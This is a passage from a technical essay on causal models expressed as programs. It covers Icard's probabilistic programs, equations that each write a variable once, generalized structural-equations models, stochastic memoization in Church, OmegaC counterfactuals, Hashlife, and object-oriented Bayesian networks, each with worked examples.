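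The fact that a model is a program therefore implies very little about the shape of its graph. The graph may have cycles, or variables with infinitely many direct causes, and it need not divide into parts with few connections between them. Any boundaries between such parts come from the way the particular program is written.

### A tortoise and a hare

To model chance, Icard adds a second tape of random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Once the bits are fixed, the program is deterministic. A particular string of k bits has probability 2^(−k), which gives:

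```
P(result) = sum of 2^(-k) over every string of k bits
            after which the program halts with that result
```

The probabilities of all results may add up to less than 1, because the program may never halt. Icard allows this, and a race between a tortoise and a hare shows why:

```
T[0] = 1;  H[0] = 0;  t = 0
while H[t] < T[t]:
    T[t+1] = T[t] + 1
    H[t+1] = H[t]
    if flip(1/4):  H[t+1] = H[t] + uniform(1, 7)
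    t = t + 1
```

The tortoise moves one place at every step. The hare jumps a quarter of the time, by between one and seven places, so it also averages one place per step. The hare catches up with probability 1. If the tortoise were even slightly faster, the hare might never catch up. A rule that programs must halt with probability 1 would therefore allow the original race but exclude this one, even though the two are almost the same.

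Icard puts the probability that H[2] is at least T[2] at about 0.36. At time 1 the tortoise is at 2, and the hare catches it with a jump of two or more, which has probability 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14. At time 2 the tortoise is at 3. A hare that is still at 0 needs a jump of at least three (probability 5/28), and a hare at 1 needs at least two (3/14). The total is:

```
3/14 + (3/4 × 5/28) + (1/28 × 3/14) ≈ 0.36
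```

The first term covers races that ended at time 1. In those races, the program never writes H[2] or T[2], so both are still 0 and H[2] ≥ T[2] holds. The probability that the hare catches up at exactly time 2 is only about 0.14.

If we intervene to set H[1] to 1, the hare is certainly behind at time 1, and the probability falls to 3/14, or about 0.21. Observing that H[1] is 1 gives the same probability, because no earlier chance event affects both H[1] and what happens next.

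Icard also asks what would have happened in a particular race if the hare hadn't moved at the first step. In the actual race, it moved one place at the first step, stayed where it was at the second, and jumped three places at the third, which brought it level with the tortoise at 4. Following Pearl, Icard conditions the program on what happened, intervenes to set H[1] to 0, and runs it again. The altered program still reads the random bits for the first jump, although it doesn't write the result, so the later moves stay the same and the hare is only at 3 at time 3. To catch up at time 4, it needs a new jump of at least two places, which again has probability 3/14.

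Icard's definition of direct cause gives this program's graph many more arrows than the two infinite chains, one for each animal, that he describes. Suppose we hold H[1] at 1. If T[1] is 2, the race continues and H[2] is at least 1. If T[1] is 1, the race is over and H[2] stays at 0. T[1] is therefore a direct cause of H[2]. Every position of either animal directly causes all later positions of both, because it could end the race. We could avoid the extra arrows by treating unwritten positions as missing instead of as 0, but the figure of 0.36 depends on treating them as 0.

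The two positions at time 9 are enough to predict H[10], but a Markov blanket read off the arrows would contain every earlier position in the race.

### Pencils for students who don't exist

In Icard's third example, students taking an exam often forget their pencils. A student is prepared if they brought a pencil or if there are enough spares for everyone who needs one. Suppose all the students are prepared. If there had been five more students, would they all have been prepared?

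In the program, N is the number of students and C is the number of spare pencils. M indicates whether some mechanism guarantees as many spare pencils as students. S[i] is 2 if student i brought a pencil, 1 if not, and 0 if there is no such student. A[i] uses the same values to indicate whether student i is prepared. E indicates whether there are enough pencils.

```
M = draw_M();  N = draw_N()
C = N if M else draw_C()
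for i from 1 to N:  S[i] = draw_S()
E = 1 if C >= (number of i with S[i] = 1) else 0
for i from 1 to N:  A[i] = max(S[i], E + 1)
```

If the mechanism exists, five more students would certainly have been prepared too. If it doesn't, and spare pencils are usually scarce, there were probably just enough pencils by luck, and too few for five more students. Learning that everyone is prepared also makes the mechanism more likely. Suppose the mechanism exists in 20% of cases, and that without it everyone is prepared only 5% of the time. After we learn that everyone is prepared, the probability of the mechanism is 83%. If 10% of the lucky cases would have had enough pencils for five more students, the probability that those students would have been prepared too is 85%.

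The program needs no preset limit on the number of students. The variables S[1], S[2] and so on continue forever, and the intervention on N brings five more of them into use. This intervention differs slightly from the kind Icard defines, because it adds 5 to the existing value of N instead of setting N to a fixed value. The broader definition in *Causal Abstraction* covers it.

The arrows in this graph don't all stand for causes in the everyday sense. N determines whether student i exists, and M determines whether C depends on N. Icard acknowledges that his definition blurs these differences, but he sees this as an advantage because the sentence about five more students combines causal and non-causal dependence, and the program treats both the same way.

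Boundaries are harder to find in this example. E depends on every S[i], so the Markov blanket of S[5] includes all of E's other parents, one for each of infinitely many other possible students. If 20 students turn up, only 19 of those parents matter, but we can't tell which from the graph alone.

### Two variables with the same random bit

The graph of a program can also show variables as independent when they are not. Suppose a program sets both X and Y to the first random bit, so they are always equal. Neither variable directly causes the other, so the graph has no path between them, and d-separation classifies them as independent. Pearl's sprinkler model rules this out by assuming that the noise terms are independent, but a program can use the same random bit any number of times.

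Icard suggests two repairs. We can add the random bits to the graph as nodes, with arrows to the variables that depend on them, or we can allow only programs in which no bit directly causes two variables. He says that the usual proof that d-separation guarantees independence works with either repair. He leaves open whether the programs allowed under the second repair can still produce every probability distribution that other programs can.

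The second rule excludes some harmless programs. Suppose flip(1/4) in the race reads two bits and succeeds if both are 1. If the hare jumps at the first step, the third bit on the tape helps determine how far. Otherwise, the third bit helps determine whether the hare jumps at the second step. The bit is therefore a cause of both H[1] and H[2], which breaks the rule, even though each run uses the bit only once and so creates no hidden dependence. To follow the rule, a programmer has to give every variable its own supply of random bits.

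Separate supplies of random bits also make counterfactuals more reliable. The exam program draws the number of spare pencils before it gets to the students. If it did so afterwards, five more students would use up the random bits that had determined the number of pencils, so that number might change just because more students came.

The d-separation test can fail when a program overwrites a variable, even if only one line reads a random bit. Suppose a program sets X to a random bit, copies X into Y and Z, and then resets X to 0. The graph has arrows from X to Y and Z, so Y and Z should be independent given X. But X always ends at 0, while Y and Z are random and always equal. Under Icard's definition of when a variable depends on a bit, Y and Z both depend on this one, so adding the bit to the graph reveals the problem. However, a rule that used this definition to ban the program would also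 ban one that sets X to a random bit and Y to X, where d-separation works.

This makes it risky to infer boundaries from a program's graph. Two regions may have no arrows between them and still vary together because they use the same random bits. If the graph includes the bits, a blanket may have to include some of them, even though nobody in the modelled world can observe these coin flips. Giving every variable its own noise avoids both problems but brings back the independence assumption that Pearl's equations started with.

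### Programs that write each variable once

In 2019, Ibeling and Icard looked for the programs that do behave like structural equations. For the equations, they keep their rule that every variable has a whole-number time, and they also require a single program that can compute any variable from the values of the earlier ones. Such equations have exactly one solution under every intervention, even with infinitely many variables.

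They allow a program to write each variable only once. The program needn't halt, and usually can't if it has infinitely many variables, but it must eventually get to each of them under every computable intervention. It must also be functional and monotone. A program is functional if holding variables at the values they would have had anyway changes nothing else. It is monotone if there is a computable way to assign times to the variables so that influence only goes from earlier to later ones. X influences Y if changing X changes Y under at least one intervention on other variables, so influence is broader than direct causation.

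They prove that the two classes support the same counterfactuals. For every set of equations of this kind, some program gives the same values under every computable intervention, and vice versa.

To turn equations into a program, Ibeling and Icard write a loop over all the variables. For each variable, the program checks whether the value is already on the tape and, if not, computes it from the equation. If the equation uses an earlier variable that is still blank, the program calls itself to compute that one first. These calls always end, because each goes back to an earlier time and the times start at zero.

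To get an equation for X from a program, Icard and Ibeling hold all the other variables at known values and run the program until it writes X. The functional condition ensures that the program's own results satisfy these equations, because holding the other variables at the values they would have had anyway makes no difference.

Several of the earlier examples fall outside the theorem. Bea and Cam's program isn't functional, because holding BeaGoes at 1, the value it ends with anyway, changes whether Cam goes. The plant program `branch` doesn't qualify because its chain of totals has no first member. The factorial qualifies if the list of variables stops at f(0), with f(n) at time n. Ibeling and Icard also consider models that may have no solution under some interventions. Every set of equations then still has a matching program, but some programs have no matching equations, so for recursive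 programs that may not finish, the equivalence holds in only one direction.

Within the two classes, composition is valid again. Ibeling and Icard give a complete list of axioms for reasoning about such models, and prove that checking a finite set of counterfactual claims for consistency is NP-complete. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. The problem is also NP-complete when the number of variables is finite, so allowing infinitely many makes it no harder in this sense.

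A proposed solution consists of an order for the variables mentioned in the claims and a value for each variable under each intervention mentioned. To check it, we look for pairs of interventions that give all the variables before X in the order the same values and don't set X. X must then have the same value under both. In the claims about Alf, the interventions "Alf in trouble" and "Alf in trouble and Bea going" give Alf and Bea the same values, but Cam goes under only one of them. No order of the three variables avoids this conflict, so the claims are inconsistent for models of this kind.

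This is compatible with Icard's result that whether an arrow exists is undecidable. A consistency check only has to determine whether some model fits a few claims, and all the variables that the claims don't mention can be constants. Finding an arrow requires working out what one particular program would do under infinitely many interventions. Ibeling and Icard point out that in rich probabilistic programs it may be impossible to decide whether one variable influences another.

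The theorem also holds for models with chance. In *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy*, Ibeling and Icard (2020) give the equations an infinite supply of independent random bits, like the random tape of a program. Once the bits are fixed, the program and the equations are both deterministic, so the earlier proof applies. They also show that a computer can check whether claims about counterfactual probabilities are consistent using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the claims. Even with the theorem, d-separation can wrongly imply that variables are independent, because the equations can share random bits just as programs do.

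### Causal models without equations

Whole-number times don't suit systems that change continuously. The charge in an electrical circuit at one moment depends on the charge at every earlier moment, and no moment comes immediately before another. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) shows that without a first cause, equations can have more than one solution even when there is no cycle. Suppose X1 = X2, X2 = X3, X3 = X4 and so on forever, and each variable is 0 or 1. The variables can then be all zeros or all ones. Ibeling and Icard use the same chain to show that, in their logic, any finite number of its links is consistent, but all of them together are impossible in a model where times start at zero.

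Cutting continuous time into small steps would require a modeller to choose a step size, write new approximate equations and check that the answers don't depend on the step size. Peters and Halpern instead do without structural equations. Their generalized structural-equations model (GSEM) is a function that takes the values of the outside variables and an intervention and returns the set of possible outcomes. The only condition is that, in every outcome, the variables set by the intervention have the values it gave them. The modeller can also specify which interventions are allowed.

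They apply this to a circuit with a capacitor that breaks if its charge exceeds 6. Without intervention, the charge at time t is 4 − 4cos(t/2), which passes 6 shortly after time 4. If the operators set the charge to 0 at time 4, the current is still flowing, and the charge later climbs above 9. If they set the current to 0 at time 4, the charge never goes above about 5.7. In a GSEM, the outcome of each intervention is the solution of the usual differential equations, restarted from the changed value.

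GSEMs can also describe some situations that structural equations can't, even with only a few variables. In one of Peters and Halpern's examples, Suzy turns over one of two shells and the house turns over the other. She wins a dollar if she turns over the first. Both shells end up turned over either way, so her winnings can't be computed from their final state. Adding a variable for her choice would solve this, but Peters and Halpern argue that the intervention already records her choice. A program could model this game using Ibeling's trick, by testing which shell the intervention holds fixed.

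GSEMs don't have to satisfy composition. In *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021), Halpern and Peters start from axioms that hold for all GSEMs and find out what each further axiom adds. Composition corresponds to a property they call coherence. A GSEM is coherent if, whenever an outcome of an intervention gives certain other variables certain values, it remains a possible outcome when we also set those variables to those values. Bea and Cam's program defines a GSEM, since it gives an outcome for each intervention, but the GSEM isn't coherent.

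This generality means giving up the graph, because without equations there are no parents or arrows. As a result, d-separation and structural blankets can't be applied. Peters and Halpern consider the loss worth accepting. A GSEM also needn't have a short description, or even be computable, whereas the models in Ibeling and Icard's theorem always come with a program.

Halpern and Peters can still define acyclicity for such a model. There must be an order in which changing a variable never affects the earlier ones, considered jointly. In their example, A, B and C are each 0 or 1, and the allowed interventions set one variable at a time. A and B are equal if C is 0 and differ if C is 1. Either way, A can be 0 or 1, and so can B. Someone who checked A and B separately would find no effect of C on either, although C determines which pairs of values are possible.

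## Probabilistic programming languages: copying a subroutine or sharing its result

Ibeling and Icard's equivalence holds for programs that write each variable once. It doesn't settle what counts as one variable when a program calls the same subroutine twice with the same argument. The Fibonacci program does this constantly:

```
def f(n):
    return 1 if n <= 2 else f(n - 1) + f(n - 2)
```

To find that f(5) is 5, the program makes nine calls: one each to f(5) and f(4), two to f(3), three to f(2) and two to f(1). With memoization, it stores each result and looks it up when the same argument recurs, so it has only five variables. For f(30), the plain program makes 1,664,079 calls, while the memoized one has 30 variables. Both return the same number, and programmers usually think of memoization as a way to save time.

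### Three ways to change f(3)

The two versions can give different results after an intervention. As in Wentworth's diagrams, changing f(3) from 2 to 11 in the plain program makes f(5) 14 if we change one call and 23 if we change both. In the memoized program, f(4) and f(5) both use the same stored value, so f(5) can only be 23.

We can also edit the template, the text of `f`. If we add 1 to every sum, f(3) becomes 3, f(4) becomes 5 and f(5) becomes 9. To target f(3) alone, we can add a line that returns 11 when n is 3. Then f(5) is 23 in both versions, as if we had changed the stored value.

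The edit and the change to a stored value have different effects when the extra line is random. Suppose the line flips a fair coin and returns 11 or 2. The plain program flips the coin twice, so f(5) is 5 a quarter of the time, 14 half the time and 23 a quarter of the time. The memoized program flips it once, so f(5) is either 5 or 23 with equal probability. The average is 14 in both programs.

Whether the model should copy a subroutine or share its result depends on what the program describes. If it describes a computer making nine calls, someone with access to the machine could change one call to f(3) without changing the other. If it describes a clerk who works out f(3) once and writes it on a card, there is only one number to change. The same choice arises in modeling the decisions of two robots that run the same code.

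### One draw for each object

Church, a probabilistic programming language from 2008, lets the programmer choose between copying a subroutine and sharing its result. A random procedure normally makes new draws at every call, but the operator `mem` makes it reuse its first result for each argument. *Church* (Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with two coin flips. Separate flips agree half the time, while two calls to a memoized flip always agree. Using `mem` this way is called stochastic memoization, and it changes the model as well as the running time.

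`mem` is mainly used to give objects lasting properties. *Models, simulation, and degrees of belief*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines a function that picks a person's eye colour at random from blue, green and brown. Without `mem`, calling the function twice for Bob gives different colours two-thirds of the time. With `mem`, Bob's colour is picked once and kept for the rest of the run, and Alice's is picked separately. The programmer doesn't have to list the people in advance, so this one line defines a variable for each of infinitely many possible people.

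Goodman and colleagues interpret `mem` as drawing a value for every possible argument at once. A computer can't do that, so it draws each value when the program first calls the function with that argument. The probability of a run then depends only on the values it used, because the probabilities of the possible values for each unused argument add up to 1.

Memoization also affects inference from evidence. In one Church example, the query is whether it rained on a certain day, given that the grass was wet. Suppose it rains on 30% of days, the sprinkler runs on half of all days independently of the rain, and the grass is wet if either happens. With memoization, the probability of rain given wet grass is 0.3/0.65, or about 46%. Without it, each mention of rain would make a new draw, so the rain in the query would be independent of the rain that wet the grass, and the probability would still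 be 30%.

The operator `DPmem` covers cases in between by sometimes reusing an old result, at a rate set by a number a. After n calls, the next call makes a new draw with probability a/(a + n), and otherwise it repeats the result of a randomly chosen earlier call. If a is 0, this is the same as `mem`, and if a is infinite, every call makes a new draw. With a = 1, two flips of a fair coin agree 75% of the time. Goodman and colleagues use `DPmem` to sort objects into classes when the number of classes is unknown. Each object keeps its class, and several objects can share one. We can intervene on a single object's class, or we can intervene on a feature of a class and affect every object in it.

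### When sharing gives the wrong model

Some models need a new random draw each time they make the same choice. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) points out that stochastic memoization doesn't work for probabilistic grammars, which generate sentences by repeatedly replacing symbols at random. For example, a small grammar in the Church paper replaces the symbol S with "S a" 20% of the time and with "T a" 80% of the time. If the program stored its first choice for S and reused it, then one time in five it would keep replacing S with "S a" and never finish a sentence.

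Memoization would also break the plant program `branch`. Its only argument is thickness, so all branches of the same thickness would have the same length and the same forks. The unrolled tree would collapse into a chain with one instance per level. Starting from a thickness of 0.8, the program would compute about 2.2 branches on average instead of 4.5. The expected total length would be the same, but lengths would vary more from plant to plant. An intervention that shortened one twig would also shorten all the others of that thickness.

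The remedy is to add an argument that identifies the branch, such as the sequence of left and right turns leading to it. Each call then has different arguments, so `mem` doesn't share results between them. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* describes the same technique for logic languages, most of which share random results automatically, without giving the programmer a choice.

In a model of a full adder, wrongly choosing between copying and sharing leads to wrong predictions about faults. Two of the adder's gates compute NAND(a, b), one for the sum and one for the carry, and each draws its own noise. Suppose the adder adds 1 and 1, with no carry coming in and every other gate working. A fault in the gate for the sum gives 3, and a fault in the gate for the carry gives 0. If a single gate supplied both the sum and the carry, the same fault would give 1.

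Saving the probabilities of a function's possible results is different from saving one random result. Pfeffer's *IBAL* describes a language that computes these probabilities and stores them in a table. A later call with the same arguments reuses the table, but the results of the two calls remain independent. To share a result in IBAL, the programmer gives it a name. If z is the outcome of a fair coin flip, then "if z then z else false" is true half the time, since both mentions of z refer to the same flip. If each mention had its own flip, it would be true a quarter of the time.

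Saved tables let repetitive programs run with much less computation, without changing the model. Pfeffer tested IBAL on a function that returns true 1% of the time and otherwise calls itself, up to a given number of times. With a limit of 1,000 calls, IBAL took 0.24 seconds.

### Keeping the noise

A counterfactual has to share something too, because it compares what happened with what would have happened under the same circumstances. Tavares, Koppel and colleagues (2021), in *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models*, built the language OmegaC for this purpose. They consider causal graphs limited because they are equivalent to straight-line programs, which are finite lists of steps without loops or branches. Every line in such a program runs exactly once, so we can draw one node for each line, with arrows from the variables it uses. If a program has branches or loops, we may not know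 from its text which lines will run or how often, so we no longer have a fixed list of nodes.

OmegaC puts all the randomness of a run into a single object, ω, and everything else is a deterministic function of it. For example, a player picks a number c, the computer draws ω from 0 to 6, and the player wins if the two numbers differ by at most 1:

```
c   = 1
win = (abs(ω - c) <= 1)
```

Suppose the player picked 1 and lost. Would 4 have won? The loss means ω was 3, 4, 5 or 6. OmegaC keeps those four possibilities, changes the definition of c and computes `win` again. The player wins in three of them, so the answer is 75%. Clunc draws new random values for each copy, so setting c to 4 would give 3/7, or 43%, which is the chance of winning the next round with a 4.

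This works only if a program doesn't fix its results too early. In most languages, `win` would already be a stored value, so changing c afterwards would not affect it. OmegaC stores the definition of `win` along with the definitions it depends on. Its do() goes through these, replaces c wherever it occurs, and computes the result from the changed definitions.

The replacement can be any expression, including one that mentions the old value. One example is an execution by two riflemen. With probability 0.7, a court orders them to fire. Rifleman B fires only on the order, but A also fires if he is nervous, which has probability 0.3. Given that the prisoner is dead, the probability that there was an order is 0.7/0.79, or 89%. This is also the probability that he would have died if A hadn't fired, since B would have shot him only on the order. OmegaC can also express queries about whether he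 would have died if it took both shots to kill him, or if A had been 20% calmer. The last query changes A's calmness but lets it still depend on its causes.

Tavares and colleagues prove that a programmer can't define do() as shorthand for the language's existing operations. The proof uses two functions that behave alike in every program without do(). One looks up a value each time it is needed, and the other looks it up once, in advance, and passes on the result. An intervention after the early lookup but before the value is needed affects only the first function. So even without randomness, whether a program computes something again or reuses an earlier result can change what an intervention does.

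### Which noise belongs to which variable

In Church, two flips are independent unless the programmer shares them. OmegaC has the opposite default. If X and Y are both defined as a coin with probability 0.5, they read the same part of ω and are the same variable. The programmer adds `~` to get an independent copy.

Computing a counterfactual also requires matching the random numbers in the two worlds, and an intervention can disrupt this by changing which lines run. Suppose a program uses five random numbers for the digits of a number and a sixth to scale it. If we ask what would have happened with four digits, a program that reads its random numbers in order will use the fifth digit's random number for the scale. The exam program would have the same problem if it drew the number of pencils after the students. Tavares and colleagues avoid this by tying each random number to a place in the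 program.

In a recursive program, a random number can't be identified by its line of code alone, because many calls run the same line. Adding a count of the visits to that line can still match the wrong numbers. Suppose each sum in the Fibonacci program has some noise. If we set f(4) from outside, the program skips the call to f(3) inside it. The remaining call to f(3) becomes the first one and would get the skipped call's noise. Labelling each random number with the whole chain of calls that led to it prevents this. If the two calls should share their result, the label should be the argument, 3.

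Keeping the noise also requires a rule for turning it into results. OmegaC's built-in coin comes up true when a random number between 0 and 1 is below the given probability. For the sprinkler that ran yesterday in the dry season, this rule gives the 25% chance that it would also have run in the rainy season. Another rule fits the same percentages, but under it the sprinkler would certainly not have run. The 25% comes from how OmegaC defines a coin, so a modeller who relies on it should have reason to think the real sprinkler works that way.

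### Reaching inside a subroutine

OmegaC's do() can replace any variable that is in scope, meaning one that can be named in the query. It can't replace a variable inside a function or an unnamed intermediate result, such as x + 2 in 2 × (x + 2). Tavares and colleagues work around this limit in a model of a diabetic patient's blood sugar, where a recursive function computes each state from the one before. At every step, the function passes the state through an extra function that returns it unchanged. To ask what would have happened if the patient had eaten more at a certain time, they replace the extra function with one that increases food at that time and leaves the state unchanged at all other times.

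They thus change a single instance by editing the template. This works because each time occurs only once in the recursion. A similar test for "n = 3" in the Fibonacci program would pick out both calls to f(3), and the answer would be 23. To get 14, the function would have to distinguish between the two calls.

*Bayesian causal inference via probabilistic program synthesis* (Witty, Jensen and colleagues, 2019) treats every intervention as an edit to source code. In its example, a student's success at a research project depends on her skill and perhaps on her belief in her own ability. An imaginary pill that fixes her belief replaces the line for belief with "b = 5". Encouragement adds 3 to the average in that line. A test of her skills changes the lines for both skill and belief, raising her skill a little and making her belief follow it much more closely. The edits are themselves programs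 that search the text for the right variable and rewrite its line. Witty and colleagues use them to learn from experiments whether belief affects success.

The models Witty and colleagues edit are straight-line programs, in which each line runs once per student. Editing the line for belief changes one variable per student, so there is no need to distinguish the template from the instance. In a language with recursion, the same search-and-replace would change every call. Witty and colleagues leave open whether code edits could also answer counterfactual questions. Rerunning the edited program generates new students, so counterfactuals would require some way to keep the old noise.

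*Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming* proposes that the author of a model should declare where others may intervene. It is the abstract of a talk by Theo Wang, Dario Stein and five colleagues. The abstract is undated but cites web pages last checked on 30 October 2025, so it is from late 2025 at the earliest. Wang and colleagues rebuild the main ideas of ChiRho, an existing causal language, as a Haskell library. The abstract describes a design and a small example, without proofs or measurements.

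In the example, a car starts if it has fuel (80%) and a working battery (90%). It didn't start this morning, and the question is whether it would have started if someone had refuelled it last night. It would have if the battery was working, which has probability 0.18/0.28, or 9/14, given that the car didn't start. The model declares an intervention point for fuel, and the compiler can determine from its type that only true or false may go there. After the intervention, fuel has two values, one for the actual world and one for the imagined world, while the battery has a single value that both worlds use. Each additional intervention doubles the number of worlds, but a variable that no intervention affects still has a single value.

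Declared intervention points would let the programmer settle the question about f(3) in advance. If both calls share one point, intervening there gives 23. With a separate point for each call, the user can also get 14. The declared points are then part of the subroutine's interface, along with its arguments and result. In Clunc, by contrast, callers can override any line, and a template's author cannot prevent it.

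### Hashlife

The gain from sharing is largest in a world that repeats itself exactly. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. In the unrolled causal graph, each cell's nine parents are itself and its neighbours one step earlier. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so an 8 × 8 square determines its central 4 × 4 square two steps later, whatever surrounds it.

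Gosper (1984), in *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces*, used this in an algorithm now known as Hashlife, which divides the grid into four squares, each of those into four smaller ones, and so on. Identical squares share a single entry in a table. *Get a Life*, a version of the algorithm in Haskell, gives each distinct square a number and stores the number of the square's future centre with it. Empty squares of every size have the number 0.

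The algorithm finds the centre of an 8 × 8 square two steps ahead by first looking up the centre of each of the nine overlapping 4 × 4 squares inside it, one step later. It fits these centres together into four new 4 × 4 squares and looks up their centres another step later. The same procedure works at every size. A square 1,024 cells wide determines its central 512 cells 256 steps later, and if the same square appears again, at any place or time, a single look-up replaces the whole calculation. There are only 65,536 different 4 × 4 squares, so the algorithm never has to apply the rules of Life directly to more than that many. An article in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, reports running patterns for trillions of steps this way.

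Each of the three ways to change f(3) has a counterpart here. If we flip one cell in a grid about a million cells wide, the algorithm has to create about 20 new squares, one of each size around that cell, and can keep the rest. If we overwrite the stored future of a square, that future changes wherever the square occurs. If we change the rules of Life, every stored future becomes useless. Long jumps also make interventions harder, because they skip the states in between. To change a cell at step 100, we have to reach that step in shorter jumps, such as 64, 32 and 4, instead of jumping 256 steps, and then continue from the changed grid.

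Hashlife saves little when the grid is disordered. There are 2^64 possible 8 × 8 squares, so in a random grid hardly any squares of that size or larger occur twice, and the table fills with entries that are never used again. Hashlife may also miss a repeated pattern, because it only compares squares at fixed positions, and a pattern shifted by one cell is divided differently among them.

Noise is a more basic obstacle, because Gosper's algorithm is for deterministic grids, where identical squares have identical futures. If cells sometimes flipped at random, reusing one stored future would repeat the same flips in every identical square. Similarly, two gardens with the same kind of sprinkler can share a template, but not a stored record of which days the sprinkler ran. For the grid, we could follow Pfeffer and store the probabilities of the possible futures instead, but the centre of a 16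 × 16 square has 2^64 possible states. The nine overlapping squares also share cells, and therefore noise, so we couldn't work out their futures separately and multiply the probabilities.

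## Object-oriented and relational networks: the interface of a reused part as its boundary

A subroutine normally affects the rest of a program only through its arguments and its result. If a reused part of a causal model works the same way, we can read its boundary from its text instead of searching for one in the unrolled graph. Koller and Pfeffer proved a version of this for Bayesian networks, which are DAGs with a probability table for each variable. D-separation applies to these networks whether or not the arrows stand for causes.

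### A car and its owner

In an object-oriented Bayesian network, a template is a class, and each instance is an object of that class. A class receives its input attributes from outside. The rest of the model can use the class's output attributes but not its encapsulated ones. The smallest objects are single variables, and larger objects contain smaller ones.

Koller and Pfeffer's main example is a car. In simplified notation:

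```
class CAR(owner):
    hidden:   type, age, mileage, maintenance, original_value,
              engine, tires, brakes, steering
    outputs:  max_speed, current_value,
              braking_power, steering_safety
```

The car's owner is a person with attributes such as age and income. The engine, tires, brakes and steering are objects with classes of their own. The engine outputs its power and reliability, and the car's maximum speed depends on the car's type and the engine's power. The rest of the engine can affect the maximum speed only through the engine's power.

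A model of an accident combines a driver, a car, the weather and a road with a few single variables, such as the damage. A user can ask for the probability of no damage, given that the driver is under 20 and the road is rural. The road's location is an encapsulated attribute, so no arrow may lead from it to the damage, but users can still ask about it or enter what they know about it. Adding a second car takes only one more line. The second car has the same probability tables as the first but its own mileage, brakes and speed.

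### Why the interface is enough

An object's interface consists of the outside variables used inside it and the inside variables used outside it. Koller and Pfeffer prove that the interface d-separates everything else in the object from everything else in the model. For example, if we know the relevant facts about the owner and the car's four outputs, learning that the tires are worn doesn't change what we should believe about the weather or the damage.

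This holds because any path from the inside to the outside must include an arrow that crosses the border. If the arrow points outwards, it starts at an inside variable that the rest of the model uses. The path includes an arrow out of this variable, so the variable can't be a collider there, and conditioning on it blocks the path. If the arrow points inwards, it starts at an outside variable that the object uses, and the same reasoning applies.

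The interface is therefore a structural blanket that we can read off the class and its use. It differs slightly from the usual blanket around a set of nodes, which lies entirely outside the set. For the car, the usual blanket would have to include the damage and its other causes, such as the state of the road. The interface doesn't need them because it contains the car's own outputs.

Koller and Pfeffer don't discuss interventions. If the arrows are causal, though, the separation also holds after any ordinary do(), because setting a variable only removes arrows and so can't open a new path. An intervention that makes a variable depend on something new, such as making the brakes respond to the weather, can add an arrow and widen the interface.

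The separation reduces the computation needed for inference because the rest of the model needs only a summary of the car. Suppose the car depends only on its owner's age and income, which have four ranges each in Koller and Pfeffer's example, and its four outputs have three possible values each. A table with the probability of every combination of outputs for every kind of owner then has 16 × 81 = 1,296 entries, however many parts the car contains.

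The full algorithm gives each object a small network of its own single variables, its interface and the interfaces of its parts. Neighbouring networks exchange tables, and two parts of an object communicate only through that object. For instance, the road depends on how wet the weather is, and this information reaches the road through the accident model. The total amount of computation is the sum of the amounts for each object, so it grows linearly with the number of objects. Within one object, it grows exponentially with the number of variables that the algorithm must consider together.

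The algorithm can also reuse one summary for two cars of the same class anywhere in the model, because the summary of a car's internal variables depends only on its class. The cars can share it until somebody enters evidence about the internal variables of one of them. Like the saved tables in IBAL, the summary holds only probabilities, so each car still has its own state.

### From 1,292 seconds to nine

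Koller and Pfeffer reported no timings for this algorithm. In *SPOOK*, Pfeffer, Koller and colleagues (1999) extended the language and measured how much the interfaces help. Their model describes a missile battalion with four batteries, each of which has 11 groups of launchers, vehicles and other units. The unrolled network has between 750 and 5,500 nodes, depending on the number of units per group.

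Evidence about one part changes the probabilities in other parts through the interfaces. The model initially gave a 6% chance that a particular battery had been hit. The chance rose to 44% when the researchers added that its battalion was under heavy fire, then fell to 28% when they added that nobody had reported damage to the battery's launchers. It rose again to 33% when they added that the surroundings offered good hiding places, which made the missing reports less informative.

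With four units in each group, a standard algorithm took 1,292 seconds to answer a query on the unrolled network. An algorithm that used the interfaces took 46 seconds, making it about 28 times faster, and reusing results between similar objects cut the time to nine seconds. The 28-fold speedup partly reflects a weakness of the standard algorithm, which uses a rule of thumb to choose the order in which it processes variables. It had to consider a group of 18 variables jointly, while the largest such group in the interface-based algorithm had eight. A better search might have found similar groups in the unrolled network, but finding the best ones is NP-hard.

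A further gain came from narrowing an interface. The battery doesn't depend on which of its launchers have damage, only on how many. If each of n launchers has damage independently with probability p, we can add them one at a time:

```
P(k of m+1 damaged) = (1 - p) × P(k of m damaged)
                      + p × P(k-1 of m damaged)
```

Ten launchers have 1,024 possible combinations of damaged and undamaged units, but the number damaged has only 11 possible values. Using this number kept the running time to 11 seconds or less, even with ten units per group, whereas listing the units separately made the running time grow exponentially with the number of units.

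SPOOK also shows how an interface can fail. In the original language, a part receives all its inputs from the object that contains it, but in SPOOK any object can refer to any other. Suppose a driver's habits depend on her car and her town, and the car's condition depends on the same town. The attributes of the car that affect the driver no longer separate her from the car's internal attributes, because the town affects both, like random bits that two variables share. Including the town in the interface would restore the separation, but it might make the interface enormous. Pfeffer and colleagues instead put all named objects at the top level and send every query through it.

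The language also allows uncertainty about which object another object refers to. If a battalion may be in the mountains or in the desert, the network includes both places and a selector variable that picks one. The battalion's interface must then cover both places, and an object that moves would need a new selector at every step.

### Parents who have parents

The interface proof assumes that the classes define a single probability distribution. Koller and Pfeffer show this by induction on depth. A single variable has depth 0, and an object that contains others is one level deeper than its deepest part. At depth 0, the probability table is the distribution. For a deeper object, we list its parts in an order that follows the arrows and multiply, as in the sprinkler model:

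```
P(all parts | inputs of the object)
  = product over the parts of
    P(part | inputs of that part)
```

The object's own inputs and the parts earlier in the order determine each part's inputs. Each part is shallower than the whole object, so the result already holds for it and its factor is unique. The product of these factors is therefore unique too.

A class that contains itself has no depth, since it would have to be one level deeper than itself. Koller and Pfeffer's rules exclude such classes, so the program `branch` has no counterpart in their language. The rules also exclude a class for people in which everybody has a mother of the same class.

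Pfeffer and Koller (2000), in *Semantics and Inference for Recursive Probability Models*, lift this restriction. They allow a variable to depend on infinitely many others if the set has a finite description, and give genetics, language and processes in time as applications. The measure-theoretic semantics of their language has to assign probabilities to sets of outcomes, because any single complete outcome of infinitely many variables may have probability zero.

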